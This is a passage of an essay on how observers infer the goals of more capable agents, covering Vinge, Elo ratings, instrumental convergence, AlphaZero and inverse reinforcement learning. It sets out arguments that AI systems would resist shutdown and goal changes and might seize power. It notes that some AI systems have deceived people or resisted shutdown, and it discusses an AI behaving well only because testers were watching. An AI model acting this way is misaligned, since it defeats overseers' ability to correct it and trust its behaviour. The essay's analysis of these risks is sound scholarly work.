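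A complete physical theory of a person can also leave out their motives. Dennett's Martians have a perfect theory of the stockbroker's body but don't see that he wants the shares.

But an interpreter who works from behaviour has to know which actions serve which goals, and may need a theory to do so. Suppose Edward's child watches a player give up her queen. The player may have seen that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, or she may be letting her opponent win because he has had a bad week. To tell from the board whether she is trying to win or lose, the child would have to work out the next few moves, which it can't do. It could ask her, but then it would have to decide whether to believe her answer.

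## Since 1993: predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Edward's child can't tell what a stronger player is trying to do because it can't work out her next few moves. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, met a similar limit when he tried to write about a mind more capable than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI, quotes Vinge's recollection of the editor John Campbell's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

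Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, extended the point from fiction to forecasting. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world. He wrote that novelists who tried to extrapolate honestly already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies for what lay beyond it, such as the rise of humans among the other animals.

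Vinge thought a mind could exceed ours in speed alone, or in some deeper way that was hard to describe. To suggest the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If a machine merely thought like a fast human, a person could follow its reasons from a written record, given long enough to read it. Vinge's wall is therefore mainly a problem for minds that are better than ours as well as faster. (Deutsch, who thinks people can explain anything explicable, would deny that there are any.)

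Some of Vinge's readers replied that animals survive around people by using very simple models of them, which cover only what affects the animals. The elephants at Amboseli don't know why a Maasai man has come, but they know enough to bunch together. People might likewise draw a few useful conclusions about a mind they mostly couldn't understand.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, explained more clearly what an onlooker can still predict. In his October 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't guess which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if they had started from another part of town.

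An astronomer normally predicts where a planet will be next year by calculating its path step by step. Yudkowsky's forecast is unusual because it skips the steps. He can skip them because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a game between Garry Kasparov, then the most famous chess player in the world, and Mr G, a lesser grandmaster. He plays too badly himself to tell the two players' moves apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change which moves he predicts, but it does make him expect Kasparov to win.

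Someone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, can't predict all of its moves. If she could, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself. This limit is now known as *Vinge's Principle*.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the limit applies only to prediction without the help of a machine. Anyone with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it on the same position and read off the next move. Like Dennett's Martian, she would have an accurate forecast and no idea what the move was for. The principle also fails in very simple games. Most adults know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superhuman opponent could not surprise them with a better move.

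How much an agent can surprise people also depends on what it can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the board. The novice could not be so sure about a program with a robot arm or access to the tournament's computers.

### What a chess rating predicts

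Chess players have a way to put numbers on forecasts of this kind. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and the difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) gives 64% for a lead of 100 points, which agrees with the formula.

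| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Because a draw counts as half a win, a score of 0.91 per game could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

A spectator can predict that the higher-rated chess player will probably win without knowing how the pieces move. A player rated 1,400 will find the moves of someone rated 2,200 harder to predict than those of someone rated 1,500, but she can be much more confident that the player rated 2,200 would beat her.

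In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fable about chess, a player named Mr Humman objects that "a simple little number" can't sum up his style, since some players are better at forks and others at pawn structures. He is right about style, but his rating would still predict his results. Ratings work because all chess players attempt the same task under the same rules. Nobody has a comparable scale for agents that do different things in the world.

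The rating also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't reliably beat every amateur if it starts without its queen. (Programmers have since built another program specially to play with fewer pieces, so this disadvantage may depend partly on a program's training.) To forecast the outcome, an onlooker must therefore know what resources each side has as well as which agent is more capable.

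### The forecast needs a goal

The Elo formula has no term for what the players want. Anyone who uses it to predict a game assumes that both players are trying to win, which is usually a safe assumption at a tournament. Yudkowsky says he can predict the outcome when Kasparov plays only because he knows what Kasparov wants.

Suppose a woman rated 2,200 at chess plays her nephew, who is rated 1,400. If she is trying to win, her expected score is 0.99. If she wants him to win, it is close to 0, because she can give away her queen or resign. A spectator who thinks the two motives equally likely should expect her to score about 0.5, the average of 0.99 and 0, which is the same as the expected score between two equally strong players. The spectator can infer from the 800-point gap that the aunt will get the result she wants, but can't infer which result that is.

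The goal also affects what the spectator should conclude from a surprising move. Arbital describes a person playing Deep Blue in a position where it has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which it will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

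If Deep Blue makes a move she had thought very unlikely, she should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found a better move than any she saw. If RandomBlue makes such a move, she should expect to win sooner, because the move is probably bad. But someone watching the aunt play her nephew could not draw either conclusion without knowing whether the aunt was trying to win.

An onlooker who trusts an agent's ability can use its results to rule out some goals. An aunt rated 2,200 who loses ten games in a row to her nephew is not trying to win. The farmer from 1700, who thought the radio astronomer was bad at collecting rain, could have reasoned the same way. If he had known that she was very good at her job, he could have concluded that she wasn't collecting rain, though he still wouldn't have known what she was doing.

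Arbital suggests that an observer can also infer a goal from a series of similar results, and then predict more of them. This is sensible, but the same result may serve several goals. A man who has driven five guests to the airport may want them to catch their flights, or he may want them out of his house. His motive will become clearer when a flight is cancelled and he either drives the guest back to his house or suggests a hotel.

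### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

An observer who doesn't know an agent's final goal might still predict some of what it will do to reach it. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, proposed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now known as *instrumental convergence*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Minsky had already argued that any intelligent species would have to economise on space, time and materials. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh analysed five predictions in detail, including Omohundro's.

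Suppose one machine's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to plant trees. Neither can pursue its goal if someone switches it off, and both could do more with extra energy and computing power. Giving the theorem machine a different goal would be a loss by the standard of its present one, because it would then prove fewer theorems. None of these reasons depends on what the theorems or the trees are for. A person who knew only that a machine had some demanding, long-term goal could therefore expect it to look for resources and to avoid being switched off, unless something else in its motives or situation prevented this.

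Arbital applies the idea to the discovery of an enormous alien machine. Metal pipes would suggest that the builders needed parts that would keep their shape, and superconducting cables would suggest that they needed to move electrical energy efficiently. An engineer could conclude that the machine had a purpose and that its builders were very capable, without knowing what the purpose was.

Instrumental convergence would let a less capable observer predict some of a more capable agent's behaviour. The imagined chimpanzee in the forest could predict that the field researcher would resist if someone took her food or her notebook. But because these subgoals serve almost any goal, they reveal very little about which goal an agent has. If the theorem machine and the tree machine are equally likely to collect energy, someone who sees a machine collecting energy learns nothing about which of the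 two it is.

There are also doubts about the prediction itself. A 2026 essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus accepts that a system might resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. But the argument assumes a system with a goal. It does not establish that a particular AI model has a stable objective it will pursue as circumstances change, or that the model could overcome every attempt to restrain it.

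The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more detailed objection. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that an AI with long-term goals has some reason to seek power, but points out that it may have stronger reasons not to. He lists four things that affect the choice:

- how much the AI wants what power would bring
- how satisfied it is with the best option that doesn't involve breaking its instructions
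- how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, such as lying
- how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt

The standard argument that an AI would seize power mostly considers which outcomes the AI prefers. Carlsmith thinks this makes sense only if the AI is so dominant that seizing power would have almost no drawbacks for it. People can make seizing power less attractive by restricting what the AI is able to do, and they can also train it to reject certain actions whatever their results. An agent trained to reject lying in this way will refuse to lie even when one lie now would save it from telling five later, whereas an observer who considered only the agent's preferred outcomes would expect it to lie.

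The time available also matters, because power takes time to acquire and use. A machine that cares only about finishing a report by noon has little reason to resist being switched off at one o'clock. Carlsmith accepts that companies will want some AI systems to pursue results over years, though he sees less commercial demand for systems that pursue them forever. He also admits that such goals will conflict with rules about how to pursue them, since the law will often rule out some of the ways an AI could make money. Omohundro's and Bostrom's idea therefore seems most reliable for an agent that cares about the distant future, has few rules about its own actions and would risk little by seeking power. An observer must already know a good deal about an agent's motives to apply it.

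### How foreign AI motives might be

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that people who build AI with current methods won't be able to foresee what it will want. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. Someone watching human evolution from outside might have expected it to produce creatures that wanted as many descendants as possible, but could not have foreseen what people actually came to like.

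The human taste for sweetness illustrates the problem. Sweetness in fruit was a good sign of energy, so selection favoured ancestors who liked it. Humans later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. An observer who knew only that selection favoured getting energy would not have predicted a demand for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training works similarly, because it rewards certain behaviour and leaves the AI with whatever drives happened to produce it.

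Carlsmith summarises the larger argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such a system would most want is one that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and bring this about.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and do so.

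The comparison with natural selection supports only the first step. It may also understate what the outside observer could predict. If she could have examined the human tongue, she would have found receptors that respond to sugar, and she could have asked what else might activate them. She would have had a better chance of predicting sweeteners from this mechanism than from the selection pressure that produced it.

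In a dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2025, two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, try to predict what the "fleshlings" on a planet will be like. The fleshlings are plainly humans. Trapaucius is sure that they will be obedient and that their emotions will seem normal to a machine. Klurl answers that nothing in their situation is strong or specific enough to guarantee that result. When the machines reach the planet, Klurl's examples of other possible results turn out to be true.

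Some readers objected that Klurl's examples came true only because Yudkowsky had taken them from real life, so the story made lucky guesses look like good reasoning. Others replied that Klurl never claims to know what the fleshlings will be like, and only denies that Trapaucius can rule out the alternatives. The second reading seems fairer to Klurl, but it leaves the dialogue giving no more reason to expect hostility than obedience, so Yudkowsky has to argue separately that most possible motives would be dangerous.

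People who trust current AI systems also tend to have a better reason than Trapaucius, who supposes that obedience comes naturally to every mind. They point out that language models learn from human writing, which is full of examples of people following instructions, and that developers can then train a model to behave in a way it already represents.

This is also Carlsmith's main reason to doubt the first step. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness directly, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model, however, acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to train it to act as an assistant. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI might know what honesty is without caring about it, but he thinks its motives are more likely to form around human concepts if it has those concepts early.

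He also complains that pessimists use the evidence selectively. They take an AI system's strange behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that AI motives are hard to shape, but they don't take good behaviour in such situations as a sign that shaping them may be easier. In his view, AI systems that have deceived people or resisted shutdown so far have mostly done so for recognisable purposes, such as completing a task. He still finds some of their written reasoning creepy. He thinks it quite plausible that their motives would look very strange to us if we understood how the systems worked, and that this will remain true of more powerful systems.

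Carlsmith's other reply is that strange motives might still be safe. If people meant to hand the future to an AI and let it pursue its goals without limit, those goals would have to be almost exactly right. But he only wants AI systems to follow instructions and reject any opportunity to seize power or resist correction, and he thinks they could do this reliably without thinking as people do. He compares them to image-recognition programs, which make mistakes no person would make but still classify most pictures well enough to be useful.

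An interpreter could benefit from such an AI without understanding its motives, but she would find it harder to know when to trust it. Suppose an AI has turned down every chance to copy itself to another computer. It may be following a rule against copying itself, or it may have noticed that its testers were watching. Its record is the same either way, so she needs to know the reason to predict what it will do when nobody is watching. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on such motives to restrain machines more capable than people, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

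Designers might also make an AI's motives familiar on purpose. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* examines whether the designers of a future AI that works more like a brain could give it something like the social and moral drives that people are born with. If they succeeded, people could interpret it partly by consulting their own motives, as Romanes did with animals. But nobody yet knows what code would produce such drives.

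The point about human writing seems the strongest in this dispute because it rests on an important difference between AI training and natural selection. It applies less well to motives formed under reward, which may be more like the taste for sweetness.

### Humans and gorillas

People who expect AI to become much more capable than humans often compare our future position with that of gorillas. Humans are not especially strong, but their intelligence has given them so much power that the fate of gorillas depends on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). According to *Notes from the Circus*, Bostrom used the same example in a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Carlsmith has also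 written about AI as something like another species. According to a summary in *agi farm*, he thinks the comparison lets people draw on their long experience of other animals and of unequal power.

*Notes from the Circus* objects that the gorilla comparison conveys helplessness without giving an argument. Anyone who uses it should explain which abilities give humans power over gorillas, whether an AI has them, and how it would use them against people who resisted. The essay adds that "intelligence" has several meanings. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, while Bostrom means roughly the ability to find means to an end. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other, and neither shows that a system has interests of its own.

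This is a good objection to treating the comparison as proof, but the comparison does show that one species can control another's future without hating it or even paying it much attention. It also shows how a weaker party might fail to notice which actions matter. A gorilla that sees surveyors hammering pegs into the ground can learn that the surveyors are harmless without knowing that they are planning a road.

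Several other features of the comparison don't carry over:

| | Gorillas facing humans | Humans facing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who made the stronger party** | Gorillas did not make humans | People design, train and test AI |
| **Common ancestry** | They share an ancestor and much of their biology | They share none |
| **What the stronger party learned from** | Humans learned nothing from gorilla writing, because there is none | Language models learn from human writing |
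| **Access to the stronger party's workings** | Gorillas can't examine a human brain or rerun a human decision | Developers can read a network's activity, copy it and run it again |
| **Control at the start** | Gorillas never decided what humans could do | People decide what an AI can reach, at least at first |

The most important difference is that people build AI, so they have a chance to choose what it will want, to test it before releasing it and to stop making it. Gorillas had none of these opportunities with humans. Vinge made this point too, despite his pessimism, writing that "we are the initiators" and can set the conditions from which superhuman machines will develop. He added that it may not be clear which conditions would be right.

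However, people may build a machine without knowing what goals it will have. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written the rule it used to choose them. A language model's developers choose its training text and rewards, but they don't write its goals directly. They know far more about the model's origins than any gorilla knows about ours, but much less about its goals than Deep Blue's programmers knew about Deep Blue's. Since 2023, researchers have been investigating how well they can make up for this lack of knowledge by studying present AI systems.

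The comparison may be too reassuring in one respect. A gorilla can recognise hunger and fear in us because it feels them too, but people might have less than that in common with an AI.

Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, describes AI systems as humanity's possible "synthetic descendants" and sees similarities between colonialism and the way people exploit them. In this comparison, humans are the powerful side, at least for now, and have duties towards the machines. Understanding also looks easier than in the comparison with gorillas, because colonisers and the people they colonised could learn each other's languages. But neither comparison can show how different human and machine minds will be.

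### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

People can try to learn from a machine that outperforms them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players didn't have and teach them to four of the best players in the world: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

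When AlphaZero evaluates a position, the activity inside its network is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and searched for directions associated with the sequences of moves AlphaZero planned. They then kept only the concepts that another AI program could learn from examples and that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They taught each concept through chess puzzles chosen to illustrate it, so they didn't have to put it into words.

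The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the moves that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Puzzles shown in total |
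|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are based on 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got only one more puzzle right.

Nobody took both tests without the lesson in between, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the lesson. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. But the scores may have understated what the grandmasters learned, because after the lesson they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

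In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where one of Black's pawns could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, drew the pawn forward and left a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and could explain what it provoked. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

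Another concept, accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces, proved harder. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected the right move in a new puzzle because the opponent seemed able to stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably hadn't learned the concept, and suggest that more examples might have helped.

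Material is the closest chess equivalent of the resources in Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, since extra pieces help with almost any plan. A beginner can often predict that a strong player will take a free piece. AlphaZero gives material less weight than people do, so the beginner's rule fails in positions where AlphaZero has found a better move. Predictions about what a more capable AI would do with money or computing power might fail in the same way.

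The study also found that AlphaZero and human players seem to aim at different things, even though both try to win. Human players get tired and know that their opponents make mistakes. When they are ahead, they often simplify the position to finish the game safely, and in a drawn position they may complicate it in the hope of an error. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, with no penalty for slow wins, so it sometimes takes a long route to victory. A spectator who assumed that it was trying to win quickly, not just to win, would misunderstand those moves.

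The results suggest that people can learn some of the intermediate aims of a more capable agent if someone selects good examples and explains them with concrete calculations. That is more than the imagined chimpanzee could do, but the conditions were very favourable. The pupils were among the best players alive, tests had already shown that another program could learn the concepts, and everyone knew that AlphaZero was trying to win. A study of motives would have to withhold the program's goal. Researchers could train one program to win and another to draw while keeping as many pieces as possible on the board, then ask the grandmasters to work out each program's goal from its games.

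## Since 2000: calculating human motives from human behaviour

Since 2000, computer scientists have studied how a machine can work out an agent's goals, usually a person's, from its behaviour. Grandmasters would face the same problem with the roles reversed if they tried to work out a program's goal from its games. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as finding the reward function an agent is pursuing, given what the agent does.

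A *reward function* puts a number on how much an agent values each outcome. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and the computer searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Writing the function is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. It is much less clear what function would teach a robot to scramble an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026) repeat in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the computer is given examples of people scrambling eggs and searches for a reward function that would make their behaviour the best available.

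To do this, the computer needs a description of the *states* the person can be in, the *actions* she can take in each state, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The computer observes her policy, or a sample of it, and searches for rewards under which no other policy would earn her more in the long run.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

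A reward function that assigns zero to every outcome always passes this test. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks leads to a future at least as valuable as any other action would, a condition that Oh derives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every outcome is worth zero, every future is too, so no action is better than any other. This reward function therefore fits a person who scrambles the eggs and a person who throws them at the wall equally well.

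Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which excludes the zero reward. But this is a rule of thumb, and it can overstate the strength of a preference. If a man picks tea over coffee on a whim, someone using the rule will infer that he strongly prefers tea.

Other rival explanations are harder to dismiss. Suppose a man presses button 3 in a lift every morning and goes to the third floor. One reward function gives him a point for being on the third floor, and another gives him a point for pressing button 3. Both predict exactly what he does. In general, an interpreter can take any reward function *r* that fits a subject's behaviour and replace it with

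*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* · E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *a* the action and *s*′ the next state. *β* discounts later rewards, E is an average over what might happen next, and Φ can assign any number to each state. In the lift, let *β* be 1, and let Φ be 1 on the third floor and 0 elsewhere. The formula then adds a point for pressing the button and removes the point for being on the third floor. This leaves his total, and therefore his best policy, unchanged.

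*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behaviour alone can identify a reward function only up to a change of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar theorem for a wider range of problems, in which behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in situations the agent never reaches. For example, a man who has never been near a boat has not shown whether he would enjoy sailing.

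New circumstances can often show whether a subject wants something for itself or for what it leads to, as they can for the field researcher. If an electrician rewires the panel so that button 5 goes to the third floor, a man who wants to reach his desk there will soon start pressing 5.

Rawat and Rust describe how economists use inferred preferences to predict behaviour in circumstances that have never arisen. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so its history offers little evidence about what a large cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used the choices Danes made under the high tax to estimate what they want from cars, then calculated what they would choose under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The forecast assumes that people choose cars roughly rationally,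 and only a real change in the tax could test it.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. These estimates describe how people prefer to travel, but not why they are travelling, since someone driving to a wedding may want the same route as someone driving to a funeral.

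### Choices that look random

Real people don't make the same choice every time, so most current methods assume that they usually choose the better option and sometimes don't. The standard formula is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/*σ*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/*σ*)

*Q* is the long-run value of an action, the sum covers every action *a*′ available in that state, and a larger *σ* makes the choices more random. If two routes are worth 10 and 8 and *σ* is 1, the person takes the better one about 88% of the time. If *σ* is 10, the figure falls to about 55%.

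Economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula separately and explain it differently. Computer scientists treat the agent's choices as partly random. Economists assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that the observer can't see all of its reasons. A traveller might take the longer route because her knee hurts and the shorter one has stairs. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so an observer can't tell from the choices alone whether an odd one was a slip or had a hidden reason. When the subject knows more than the interpreter, reasoned choices can look random. The farmer from 1700 would see much of what the radio astronomer does as random, though she has a reason for all of it.

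### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by a similar calculation. It puts numbers on Dennett's intentional stance by assuming that an agent will probably take an efficient route to its goal, then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

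The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the interpreter works out the product for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of them all.

Suppose a woman leaves her office and seems equally likely to be going to the station or the library. Each turn she takes has a probability of 0.8 if she is going to the station and 0.4 if she is going to the library.

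| Turns seen | Station | Library | Probability of the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.89 |

Each turn doubles the odds in favour of the station, so three turns make it eight times as likely as the library, or 8/9.

The calculation covers only the goals that the interpreter has listed. If the woman is visiting her sister, who lives near the station, and that goal is not on the list, the calculation will still give the station a probability of 0.89 after three turns. The imagined chimpanzee had the same problem when interpreting the researcher's behaviour.

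Baker and colleagues tested the theory by showing people films of a dot moving around a simple maze. They told them the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, 16 people saw the alien set off towards one of three marked goals and, when the film paused, rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer journey and judged where the alien had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's past journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point.

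In some films the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. Two of the goals, A and B, lay beyond the wall, and the alien's latest steps fit both equally well. People still thought A was nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien going to B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers used correlation to compare people's answers with four models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Three models worked backwards from a plan, each with different assumptions about goals, and the fourth inferred the goal from the alien's latest movement.

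| Model | During the journey | Looking back | Predicting a new journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| The goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The alien may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best planning model matched people very closely in each experiment, but guessing from the latest movement did almost as well in the first, because most of the journeys were easy to interpret. The third experiment is better evidence for planning, although a different planning model matched people best there, so no single set of assumptions explains all the results.

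The correlations also measure how closely the models matched the participants' judgments, not whether those judgments were right. Participants expected the aliens to take efficient routes, as a person would. An alien that liked to walk beside walls would have misled both the participants and the models.

### The same acts, the opposite motive

All these methods assume that the interpreter already knows roughly how a subject turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair made up of a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The interpreter sees only *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

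In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Smith, who buys chocolate at the checkout although he knows it will give him hives, can illustrate the possibilities. Most people would say that he wants to avoid hives but gives in to temptation. At least four other pairs fit everything he does:

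- He wants hives and plans perversely. He nearly always does the opposite of what would get him what he wants, and the chocolate is a rare success.
- He wants nothing, and would act like this whatever he wanted.
- He gets a point for each thing he actually does, and always takes the action that scores most at that moment.
- He loses a point for each thing he actually does, and always takes the action that scores least.

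Watching Smith for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter already knows what he would do in every possible situation. Rewiring the panel could reveal what the man in the lift wanted because he planned well. If the interpreter doesn't know how someone plans, it can explain their response to the new panel by changing its account of their planning. A machine in this position, however capable, would be like Dennett's Martian, which could predict behaviour perfectly but couldn't tell what anyone wanted.

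The choice between the pairs matters if the machine is supposed to help, even though they all predict the same behaviour. In this it differs from Quine's choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part", which is harmless. A machine that infers that Smith wants to avoid hives might suggest a checkout without sweets, while one that infers that he wants hives might fill his cupboard with chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out.

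### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The first pair on the list sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we would not find the true pair by choosing the simplest, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything Smith does is a million lines long.

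1. Any pair that fits Smith can reproduce his behaviour if one feeds the reward function to the planner. No pair can therefore be much shorter than a million lines, or it would provide a shorter program for his behaviour.
2. Each of the last three pairs on the list needs only the program for his behaviour and a few extra lines. These pairs are therefore among the shortest possible.
3. The pair in which he wants hives is the true pair with two minus signs added, one to the planner and one to the reward function. It is about as long as the true pair.
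4. The true pair also has to record which of Smith's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. This probably makes it longer than the empty explanations in step 2.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, though one could invent a language in which the true pair was a single symbol. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would need many such details. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change her mind.

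The fourth step may be wrong, but the third is enough to refute the appeal to simplicity. Even if the empty explanations were longer, we still couldn't tell whether Smith wants to avoid hives or to have them by preferring shorter programs.

Davidson's principle of charity would exclude the perverse Smith, because it requires an interpreter to treat most of a subject's actions as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, because charity is a *normative assumption* about what people want or what counts as rational. They hold that an interpreter needs some assumption of this kind and can't get one from observation alone. They compare their result to David Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

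Charity isn't always enough, however. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is playing confidently. Alice calls his bet, so they will compare hands and one of them will take the money. She may want to win and think Bob is unlikely to hold those two cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. These motives are opposites, but calling is reasonable either way because her beliefs would differ too.

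### Assumptions about how people go wrong

The most common reply is to assume something about the planner. The formula for random choices is one such assumption, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Smith buys the chocolate out of weakness on nine visits out of ten, the formula treats this as a preference and implies that he values the chocolate about 2.2*σ* more than going without, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2.

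Researchers can instead model a particular weakness. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for attention. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not care about him or may not have noticed him. The method considers each simplified picture of the scene that the driver might have formed, and calculates which habits of attention would make her movements most likely. But it infers only those habits, so the interpreter must already know her goal.

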